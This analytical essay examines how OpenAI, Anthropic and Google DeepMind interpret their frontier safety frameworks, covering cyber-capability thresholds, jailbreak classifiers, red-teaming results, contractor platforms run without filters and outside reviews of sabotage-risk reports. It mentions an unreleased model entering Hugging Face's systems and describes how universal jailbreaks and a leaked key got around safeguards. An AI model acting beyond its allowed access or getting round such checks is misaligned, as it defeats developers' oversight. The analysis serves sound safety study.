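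GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The release later led to a dispute over compliance. In March, OpenAI extended the protections it had developed for that coding model to the general-purpose GPT-5.4, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. By August, OpenAI was using firmer language here too, writing that it had "assessed" GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

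### "The same principle"

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it cited its own past practice. In June 2025, as its models approached High capability in biology, it had described how it was strengthening safeguards and bringing in outside experts. In the August announcement, it wrote that it was "applying the same principle".

This is the only clear case in OpenAI's main cybersecurity announcements of August and September 2026 where the company relied on an earlier episode. It is weaker than a legal citation of precedent. OpenAI referred to its preparations in June 2025, not to the decision on ChatGPT Agent a month later, and the principle it took from them is to prepare before a model crosses a threshold. Nothing in the biology episode could help interpret "hardened" or "many". GPT-5.3-Codex was the closer precedent because it concerned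 the same kind of capability and the same sort of doubt, but OpenAI did not mention it.

OpenAI also had to adapt the principle for the Critical level, because Critical has different consequences from High. High safeguards apply mostly at release, so a developer can treat a model as High and lose little if that classification turns out to be wrong. At Critical, the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not announce in August that it would treat Astra as Critical in every respect, and some training continued under stricter controls.

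The text gives some support for this middle course. OpenAI says that additional safeguards during development are necessary for models that it has "forecasted to reach" Critical as well as for those that have reached it. On 18 August it wrote that it had "determined that Astra models may have" a critical level of capability, so it made a determination while still uncertain whether they had it.

### Matching Astra to the Critical threshold

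OpenAI reached its positive finding on 1 September without reinterpreting the rule. It said that it had gathered more evidence and run more tests since August, which supports the view that its doubt had been about the model. OpenAI released the model two days later and repeated its paraphrase of the threshold almost word for word in its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI never said which of the two conditions Astra had met for the Critical threshold, though its paraphrase follows the first. The system card contains much more evidence than the announcement, including tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

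| Words of the threshold | Published evidence | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" (working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) | Attacks that took over a browser's host computer and gained full control of an operating system | Very little |
| "of all severity levels" | Several very severe flaws | Whether success with severe flaws implies success with lesser ones |
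| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | A browser, an operating system and a JavaScript engine; in Irregular's tests, also mobile phones and cloud databases | How many systems are enough, and which ones are critical |
| "without human intervention" | Experts supervised but could not offer ideas | Whether a follow-up instruction counts |
| "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, from a high-level goal | Astra solved 9 of Irregular's 10 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59% | Whether those targets were hardened |

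OpenAI's most useful interpretation was of the phrase "without human intervention". Its description of the expert-led tests amounts to a working definition that another assessor could apply to a different model. People who use AI to look for software flaws usually steer it towards promising areas and away from dead ends. In these tests, the experts could supervise only for safety and to check results. They could not share knowledge or ideas or influence the direction of the research. Astra received a goal, the software's source code and some common tools.

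One episode is a borderline case under that definition. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Telling Astra that it had the wrong target is not technical advice, so it seems fair to call the work autonomous. A strict reader could still object that a person had checked the result and set the next task.

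The term "hardened" is more contentious. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In Irregular's test of finding and exploiting flaws in real products, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest class.

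The two sets of results are compatible. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a success under generous conditions counts for more than a failure under restricted ones. The threshold also uses the word "hardened", not "fully hardened", so OpenAI's finding implies that a model can be Critical even if it still fails against the best-protected systems. That reading makes the threshold easier to reach, and is reasonable because most of the world's critical systems are not protected to the highest standard.

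The finding that Astra is Critical is a more useful guide for later decisions than any of OpenAI's precautions. Any model at least as capable as Astra in every relevant respect should also be Critical, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of a model below the threshold. The definition of human intervention will help classify a model that falls between them, but the word "many" will not, because it is left unexplained.

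### The UK institute's test

New evidence on the second condition arrived three months after the release. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, the government institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

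The test fits the second condition better than most of OpenAI's own evidence does. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find attack paths that nobody had designed. That is a fair reading of "novel strategies". The network was artificial, but only the first condition refers to "real-world" systems. The network also had stronger security controls than the small company network that no model had fully compromised until April 2026.

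The setting was still easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. That is the right choice for a capability threshold, since under the framework the company assesses what a model can do before assessing how well it has restrained the model. The absence of defenders matters more. If "hardened" includes people who respond to an intrusion, Zero Energy was not fully hardened. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded in only 52% of attempts, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that defenders could make a difference.

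The AI Security Institute sees its results as a sign of rapid progress in cyber capability since April 2026. The results cannot have been a reason for OpenAI's September decision, but they make it less likely that the company was mistaken. They also show a clear gap between Sol and Astra, consistent with where OpenAI placed the threshold.

### Self-improvement: a finding of "not reached"

OpenAI's third category covers models that speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Like Anthropic's abandoned threshold for entry-level researchers, this one compares the model to a human worker, but it measures the worker's effect on colleagues.

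OpenAI found that Astra fell short of High. OpenAI's main test consists of 41 real faults in the company's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), more than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the indicative score for High. The other four tests cover tasks such as writing efficient code for OpenAI's chips and training small models.

None of the five tests measures the effect that the threshold describes. An assistant that solves 32 of 41 hard faults could save a research team a lot of time, or very little if the team spends most of its week on other work. Someone predicting the decision on the next model would have to watch the test scores, because OpenAI does not explain in the card how they relate to a mid-career engineer. Anthropic's August Risk Report could be more useful to that person, because in it the company at least compared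 the speed of its research with and without AI.

### A framework due for replacement

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, so OpenAI had to apply a part of the policy that it had regarded as unfinished.

On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The headline refers to a breach in which a different unreleased OpenAI model entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, applying monitoring, alignment and security throughout training.

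OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. In September it still described its guidelines for training runs as initial and likely to change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) is organised by stage of development, from research through internal use to public release, rather than by threshold.

The rule that OpenAI interpreted in the Astra decision is still in force for now. If the new framework keeps the phrase "without human intervention", the conditions of the expert-led tests will remain a guide to what it means. If OpenAI instead replaces the Critical threshold with requirements that apply at each stage of training, most of what the Astra decision settled will lapse after a few months, much as Anthropic's reading of its entry-level research threshold did.

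### Google DeepMind's separate alarm

Google DeepMind can act early without placing a model at the dangerous level. Its Critical Capability Levels play the same role as OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and it sets alert thresholds below them. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing.

In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cybersecurity level, and that it was speeding up its work on safeguards. In August, about two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT Agent, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for its first level on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google did not find that either model had reached the corresponding level.

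Suppose both companies set the main threshold at 30 successes in the hypothetical trial, Google sets its alert at 25, and a new model produces 27. Google can truthfully announce that the model has passed the alert without changing what the main threshold means. OpenAI would probably "treat" the model as High and explain that the evidence is not definitive. A few models later, people may remember only that a model with 27 successes was High.

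OpenAI's indicative scores serve part of the same purpose, since passing one means that a model may have crossed the threshold. But each score applies to a single test, and the framework has no name for a model that passes several tests without settling whether it has reached the threshold. OpenAI has therefore had to use "High" both for models that have reached the threshold and for those that might have.

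The drawback of a separate alarm is that a company can leave a model at the alert level for as long as the evidence is mixed, and so avoid deciding what the main threshold means. Google's approach keeps the meaning of its thresholds from drifting but does not make it clearer.

### Does one company's decision guide another?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all took precautions over biological weapons within just over ten weeks in 2025. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High on 17 July, and Google reported the Deep Think alert at the start of August. The companies' models were improving at a similar pace, which would have produced this order even if none had followed another. When OpenAI explained its decision on ChatGPT Agent, it compared the model only with its own earlier ones.

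There is better evidence that the companies borrow procedures. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. When OpenAI declined to publish its detailed biological attack scenarios in the Astra card, it cited the Frontier Model Forum's work on information too dangerous to share. All three companies belong to the forum.

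Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk already created by other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must acknowledge the change publicly, find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. To use this clause, OpenAI would have to apply its own thresholds to the competitor's model. The competitor's published finding would be useful evidence but not conclusive, because the two companies' rules differ.

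One company's finding is of limited use to another when their thresholds differ. Lawyers call a ruling from another country's courts persuasive, meaning that a judge may learn from it but need not follow it. Judges give such a ruling the most weight when the two countries' laws are similar. OpenAI's baseline is a novice's chances with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has named no baseline since February 2026. Neither company has published a careful decision about how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", but a decision by either could still inform the other, since both words raise the same problem.

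Shared tests may do more than shared reasoning to make the companies' decisions similar. On what appears to be the same set of virology questions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and OpenAI's Astra scored 56%, compared with an expert average of 22%. Both companies applied safeguards and left the main question open. An outsider could reasonably expect a third developer with a similar score to do the same, even though neither company has explained what that score means for a novice trying to make a weapon.

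## Decisions about whether safeguards were good enough

Once a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards, it has to decide whether the ones it has built are good enough. Frameworks usually describe the result that safeguards must achieve and leave the means to the developer. Similarly, if a building code requires a roof to withstand a severe storm but doesn't specify the bolts, builders learn what the code requires mainly from the roofs that inspectors approve.

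In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the detailed controls it had required for ASL-3 with "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" requirements, so that it could adapt as safeguards improved. By May 2025, it had two such standards. The deployment standard required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and the security standard required it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

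Both standards had more specific criteria, but most of these left a lot open too. One criterion required red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic said in a footnote that it was not specifying how long the testers should try or what would count as a pass.

### How Anthropic interpreted "robust"

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) begins by interpreting the deployment standard. The company's decision on whether Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards included no comparable interpretation. Anthropic acknowledged that the standard could reasonably be read in several ways. It took the standard to require identifying the most likely ways that AI could help individuals make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and then putting "significant obstacles" in their way.

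Anthropic rejected two stricter readings of its policy. One would have required it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other to have defences that never failed on the likely paths. It pointed out that the policy provided for monitoring and quick repairs, which assumes that defences will sometimes fail. It also thought the policy's commitment to "proportional" and "iterative" measures ruled out extreme restrictions with little benefit.

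These are good arguments against requiring perfection, but the red-teaming criterion could be read as requiring something less. It required Anthropic to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. A significant obstacle could still leave an attacker with a one in four chance of getting past it, which few people would call highly unlikely. Anthropic listed its test results under this criterion without saying what chance of success would have been too high.

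The interpretation also determined which attacks mattered. Anthropic expected the typical attacker to have basic technical training and to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Experts had told it that making these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and often goes wrong. To get that much help, an attacker would need a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. A jailbreak that worked on only one question would be of little use, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across a whole subject. It did not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

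The deployment measures covered only CBRN weapons because the policy required them only for that threshold. For a model that could automate entry-level AI research, the policy required the security standard but not the deployment standard.

Anthropic admitted that its safeguards would protect less well if attackers needed only a little help, for example if someone could get a good plan from the model in one sitting and carry it out alone. The company thought this less likely and "provisionally excluded" it from the main analysis.

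### The case that the deployment standard was met

The main defence was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check users' questions and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples it generated from a written list of prohibited, borderline and harmless uses. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

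Other measures were meant to catch what the classifiers missed. Slower and more powerful classifiers searched past conversations for jailbreaks, and outside firms watched public forums and black markets for them. Anthropic also paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It manually vetted some users who had a legitimate need and exempted them from the filters.

Much of the evidence came from a public challenge to get a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed an average of about 50 hours. Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair the classifiers. Retraining them on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

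Anthropic warned that the classifiers protecting Opus 4 might be weaker than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. However, the release version blocked 98.3% of a set of previously collected attacks, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

Anthropic concluded that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. This is the closest the company came to putting a number on "robust", but it was a forecast, not a limit. If jailbreaks turned out to be far more common, Anthropic expected to notice and to "consider costly remediations". It added in a footnote that periods when the classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions, which it expected to be rare, would be somewhat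 worse than periods with a universal jailbreak available.

This decision is more useful as precedent than the finding that Opus 4 might need the safeguards, because Anthropic chose between competing interpretations and gave reasons that would apply to other models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve the safeguards, so the interpretation did not come from technical staff alone.

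### Security, and an amendment eight days earlier

For the security standard, Anthropic considered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, some of its own employees and state-backed groups that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excluded states that specifically targeted the company, along with about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee who wanted access to the weights needed a second person's approval, and company laptops would run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The weights of a large model take up so much space that a limit like this can give staff much longer to notice a theft. Stealing a hypothetical two-terabyte model would take under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but about 23 days at one megabyte a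 second. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary.

Anthropic's published case for its security safeguards is thinner than its case for its deployment safeguards. It listed its security measures beside the standard's criteria but did not estimate how often an attacker might succeed. One of the few numerical criteria was that roughly 5–10% of employees should work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

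On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in version 2.2 of its policy. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Insiders counted as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees with no such access, who would find it hardest to steal a model.

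In its changelog, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger at the CBRN threshold came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. For automated research, it was worried about AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, which generally does not require stealing the weights.

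One objection is that a single theft could supply many users. Anthropic considered this in its safeguards report and thought it unlikely, partly because the thief would have to distribute the model without the company noticing and stopping the distribution. But the model would be hard to get back once people had copied it.

Critics can also object to the timing. In 2026 the blogger thezvi argued that companies should be especially reluctant to change their rules "in response to a pending event", because they will find rationalisations when they are rushing to release a model. He was writing about later changes to thresholds, but his argument fits this amendment at least as well. In Anthropic's favour, the company published the change and its reason before activating ASL-3, and requiring two people to approve access still makes insider theft harder. When it activated the safeguards, it also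 promised to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

In its May decision, Anthropic measured its security controls against the amended text, so the decision is not evidence that the same controls would have met the earlier text.

### A later rule that refers to the decision

In 2026 Anthropic stopped defining future safeguards by specific lists of controls. For models that can help make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises in version 3.4 of its policy to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". "ASL-3 protections" links to the announcement of 22 May 2025. Anthropic says these protections include "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers".

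The 2025 policy had set a standard, and the announcement described how Anthropic was trying to meet it. Now the policy refers to the announcement for part of its meaning. It is as if a building code required every new roof to be at least as strong as one an inspector approved last year. Of the decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI examined so far, this one has done the most to determine what a later rule means. Anthropic also wrote its interpretation of CB-2 into its policy, but in new words and without referring to the decision where it first adopted that interpretation.

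| Part of ASL-3 | Anthropic's account in May 2025 | What version 3.4 promises to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Real-time classifiers, at first only for biological weapons | Classifiers at least as robust as the first ones |
| Exempt users | Vetting by hand and continued monitoring | Access controls |
| Finding jailbreaks | Red-teaming, rewards, outside firms and later checks of conversations | Red-teaming, rewards and threat intelligence |
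| Protection of the weights | More than 100 controls, several of them described | "A number of noteworthy security controls" |

The promise is most specific about the classifiers, but even there "initial" could refer to the research versions that people attacked in tests or to the smaller version that protected Opus 4. The link suggests the Opus 4 version, because it leads to an announcement of what Anthropic was putting into use. If so, the minimum for chemical weapons is unclear, because that version did not cover them.

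The policy also does not specify which attacks Anthropic should use to judge whether a filter is "at least as robust" as the first classifiers. Suppose those classifiers blocked 98 of every 100 attacks known in May 2025. A filter that blocks 98 of those same attacks in 2027 could be considered as robust. But attackers will have learned new methods by then, and it might block only 60 of every 100 attacks that people actually use. If the comparison used current attacks, Anthropic would have to keep improving its filters to maintain the original level of protection.

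The policy also allows Anthropic to change the details as long as the new measures are "equally or more robust". Anthropic can therefore relax filters that go beyond the 2025 minimum, such as the extra ones it put on Fable 5 to restrict frontier biology research. It has since revised that model's biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Tightening the filters to catch more disguised attacks would therefore also block some useful medical research.

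The promise is less secure because, according to a footnote, the column containing the promise only summarises commitments made elsewhere and does not indicate "any separate or additional plans". The most relevant of these is the commitment to keep to past Risk Reports or report departures from them. When a change is lasting, Anthropic should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that it does not significantly increase risk. A company lawyer could therefore argue that Anthropic may fall below the 2025 minimum if it reports doing so. The words "we will maintain" favour the stronger reading of the promise, but the board can amend them.

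### Contractors without the filters

Anthropic uses contractors to rate and test its models' answers. From May 2025, when it first deployed the new safeguards, until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms these contractors used. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), The Next Web's account of the company's August Risk Report, puts the scale at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

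The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the filters and the logging, so reviewers could find the traffic only by going back to the raw transcripts. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many of those firms could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", the relatively unskilled attackers that the first classifiers were designed to stop. Before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models.

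This was very different from what Anthropic had described in May 2025, when it promised to keep testing whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. A platform for contractors is arguably not a product. The policy also allowed trusted users to have weaker filters, but Anthropic was supposed to compensate with other controls, such as vetting and monitoring. On these platforms the vetting was often weak, and the setting had disabled the logging that monitoring depends on.

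Anthropic had expected a serious public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in five, and classifier failures to be rare. For these 50,000 people, the classifiers were off every day for eleven months. The lapse did not affect the general public, so it does not show that the estimate for ordinary users was wrong.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

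That conclusion is plausible, since Anthropic's theory is that an attacker would need long and repeated help. The search was better suited to finding obvious requests than disguised ones, but the unskilled attackers that ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop are also less likely to disguise their requests well. Anthropic did say that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

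The Next Web also reports a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August, the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". rud.is called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade", and thezvi took it as a sign that there might be other errors.

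The published account of the ASL-3 safeguards remained the standard for judging Anthropic's conduct, even though contractor traffic went unfiltered for eleven months. Outsiders didn't know about the unfiltered traffic, so it could not establish that the safeguards were never meant to cover contractors. Course of performance in contract law works similarly, in that conduct unknown to the other party cannot settle what a contract means. Anthropic also treated the gap as a failure when it corrected its risk rating. Its disclosure followed the policy's rule on reporting departures, but that rule could help only after someone at the company had found the problem.

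### "Sufficiently minimize" at OpenAI

OpenAI's standard for a High model also specifies an outcome, which is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, its Safety Advisory Group found that the model's biological and chemical safeguards met this standard. OpenAI published a summary of the internal report behind that finding.

OpenAI claimed that its safeguards would prevent users from causing severe harm in the ways it had studied. If some dangerous help got through, OpenAI said it would detect the user and respond before severe harm occurred. It also claimed that security controls would reduce the risk that someone stole a version of the model that lacked safety training.

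OpenAI went further than its High threshold required in one respect. The threshold concerns novices, but the company also tried to stop experts from getting help with known biological weapons, because its advisers had identified this as a serious danger.

To use the model to help make a weapon, an attacker would have to get past several layers of protection. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed advice on biology that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier then screened all of ChatGPT Agent's traffic for conversations about biology, and a second model checked those conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI could also ban users, and in extreme cases might report them to the police.

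On difficult prompts from biologists with PhDs, the model gave a safe response 88% of the time without the monitors. In separate tests, the fast classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and the second monitor caught 84% of dangerous content in a set of especially hard examples. If these rates applied to the same 1,000 prompts and the layers failed independently, about 24 dangerous answers would reach the user. The real number could be higher, because an attack that gets past one layer may be more likely to get past the next, or lower, because OpenAI chose hard examples.

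These figures do not support a literal reading of OpenAI's first claim, that users "cannot cause severe harm" in the ways it studied. They fit better with the second claim, because OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent use, giving the company many chances to detect and ban them. "Sufficiently minimize" therefore came to mean blocking most dangerous answers and catching persistent users before they could finish a weapon. Anthropic relied on much the same assumption, so both companies would have to rethink their standards if one short conversation turned out to give an attacker enough help.

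OpenAI did not say what rate of failure would have been too high. Someone assessing the next model could copy the safeguard layers but would not know how much worse those layers could perform and still be sufficient.

Astra raised a different problem because a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as at release. ChatGPT Agent's main protections were designed for customers' conversations. A model still in development has no customers, but someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could cause harm during tests. Monitoring customers' questions about biology does little to prevent any of these.

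In August 2026 OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It therefore applied the requirements to individual activities instead of judging the whole model safe or unsafe to develop.

The pause is weaker evidence of what the framework requires once OpenAI has found that a model has reached Critical. OpenAI had not made that finding in August, so it could continue some work without deciding how complete a halt to development the framework requires.

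OpenAI released Astra two days after the Critical finding, which under the framework implies that it judged its safeguards sufficient for both development and public use. The release also shows that OpenAI does not treat a Critical finding as a ban on release. But testers were still trying to defeat the safeguards when OpenAI announced the finding, and the company's guidelines for training runs were still provisional.

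OpenAI's framework predates both decisions and does not mention the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent or Astra. If OpenAI replaced those safeguards with weaker ones, it could argue that the new ones still "sufficiently minimize" the risk, whereas Anthropic would have to compare any replacement for its classifiers with those of May 2025.

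## What external reviewers found when they checked the decisions

For eleven months Anthropic ran its contractor platforms without the filters it had described in public, and no outsider could have discovered this from the published documents. External reviewers sometimes see more than these documents. In the hypothetical trial, a reviewer could check the evidence (whether 30 graduates in 100 really produced a workable plan), the reasoning (whether success on a harmless problem supports a conclusion about weapons), and the company's judgment that 30 successes amount to significant help. Only the last check concerns what the threshold means, and reviewers have spent much less time on it than on the other two.

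### The survey behind the February finding

METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

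The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would have received the same answers whether all 16 had privately put the chance at 45% or at 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

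Anthropic had questioned only the people whose survey answers implied more risk, and an employee may feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but the summaries gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. It also thought the survey's framing could nudge staff towards low answers, because Anthropic had placed the key question under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

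The follow-up also casts some doubt on whether publishing an interpretation gives a company's own staff a shared standard. Anthropic had explained its reading of the entry-level threshold in November 2025, only a few months before the survey, but some of its staff may still have had a different threshold in mind. The survey question may be at fault instead, because it asked for a forecast about a model with better tools rather than a judgement about the model as it was.

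### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown this, and it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the Risk Report. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports, after months of use, of the model automating any important field of research. Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. The determination is therefore a poor guide for assessing the next model, because evidence from months of public use won't be available when deciding whether to release it.

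METR also found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. It said that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI that did everything except choose the direction of research could still speed up progress enormously. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields without arguing that AI research would become dangerous first. METR thought it probably would, but wanted Anthropic to explain why.

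The objection about acceleration is nearly a question of how to interpret the thresholds, because Anthropic's new threshold covers acceleration and the old one for entry-level researchers did not. But METR treated the objection as a weakness in the case for low risk. It did not examine whether Anthropic had interpreted either threshold correctly, or whether Anthropic should have carried a test over from one to the other.

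Anthropic gave the reviewers the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. In return, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the arrangement was still a pilot, veto publication. It made no redactions and allowed publication. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covered the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements, and so withdrew two objections and kept the rest. METR recommends that readers use the original. The expected corrections would make the record more accurate but would not change Anthropic's finding or its interpretation of the threshold.

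The review ran from early March to early May. During that time, Anthropic rewrote the threshold and published its finding on Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that METR expressly excluded from the review.

### Novel weapons, judged from public evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Independent researchers checked this decision using only what Anthropic had published. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but thought the same level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

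The reviewers' main concern was how much depended on the subjective judgement of a few people. Anthropic's case rested largely on experts finding that the model lacked strategic judgement, original ideas and a reliable sense of its own limits. Some of the exercises behind these findings may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The researchers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. For an RNA design task, Anthropic told human specialists to spend no more than two to three hours, and gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text). That many tokens cost about $50, less than a specialist earns in an hour. The researchers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to give the model more resources or show how its score changed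 as they increased.

The researchers could not examine the experts' full assessments or other unpublished data. Anthropic had let outsiders test a near-final version of the model for some other dangers, but had disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons. The researchers found this especially worrying because the company had become less confident in its own conclusion.

The review also shows how easily a threshold's meaning can shift, since it describes CB-2 in two different ways. The researchers first described it as the ability to replace extremely specialised expertise, which matches the wording used since May 2026. In a footnote, they described Anthropic as asking whether models could replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them, but acceleration alone is no longer enough under the current wording. The researchers did not say whether Mythos 5.1 would have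 crossed CB-2 under the older wording.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will act against their developers' intentions in settings where they could do great harm. This rating has the longest record of outside review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers a report in which Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic argued that this assessment would also hold for future models within a specified scope. This argument is unusually close to a written precedent, because a developer assessing a later model could start by checking whether it falls within that scope.

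Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the same rating in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the model's sabotage report with access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In August, as The Next Web reported, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change may partly reflect more cautious judgement.

The two ratings also rest on different arguments. In February, Anthropic mainly argued that Opus 4.6 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not have hidden such goals if it had them. By August, it had renamed the threat, and it first argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then estimated the harm from known misalignment and from kinds it might have missed, and finally the chance that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

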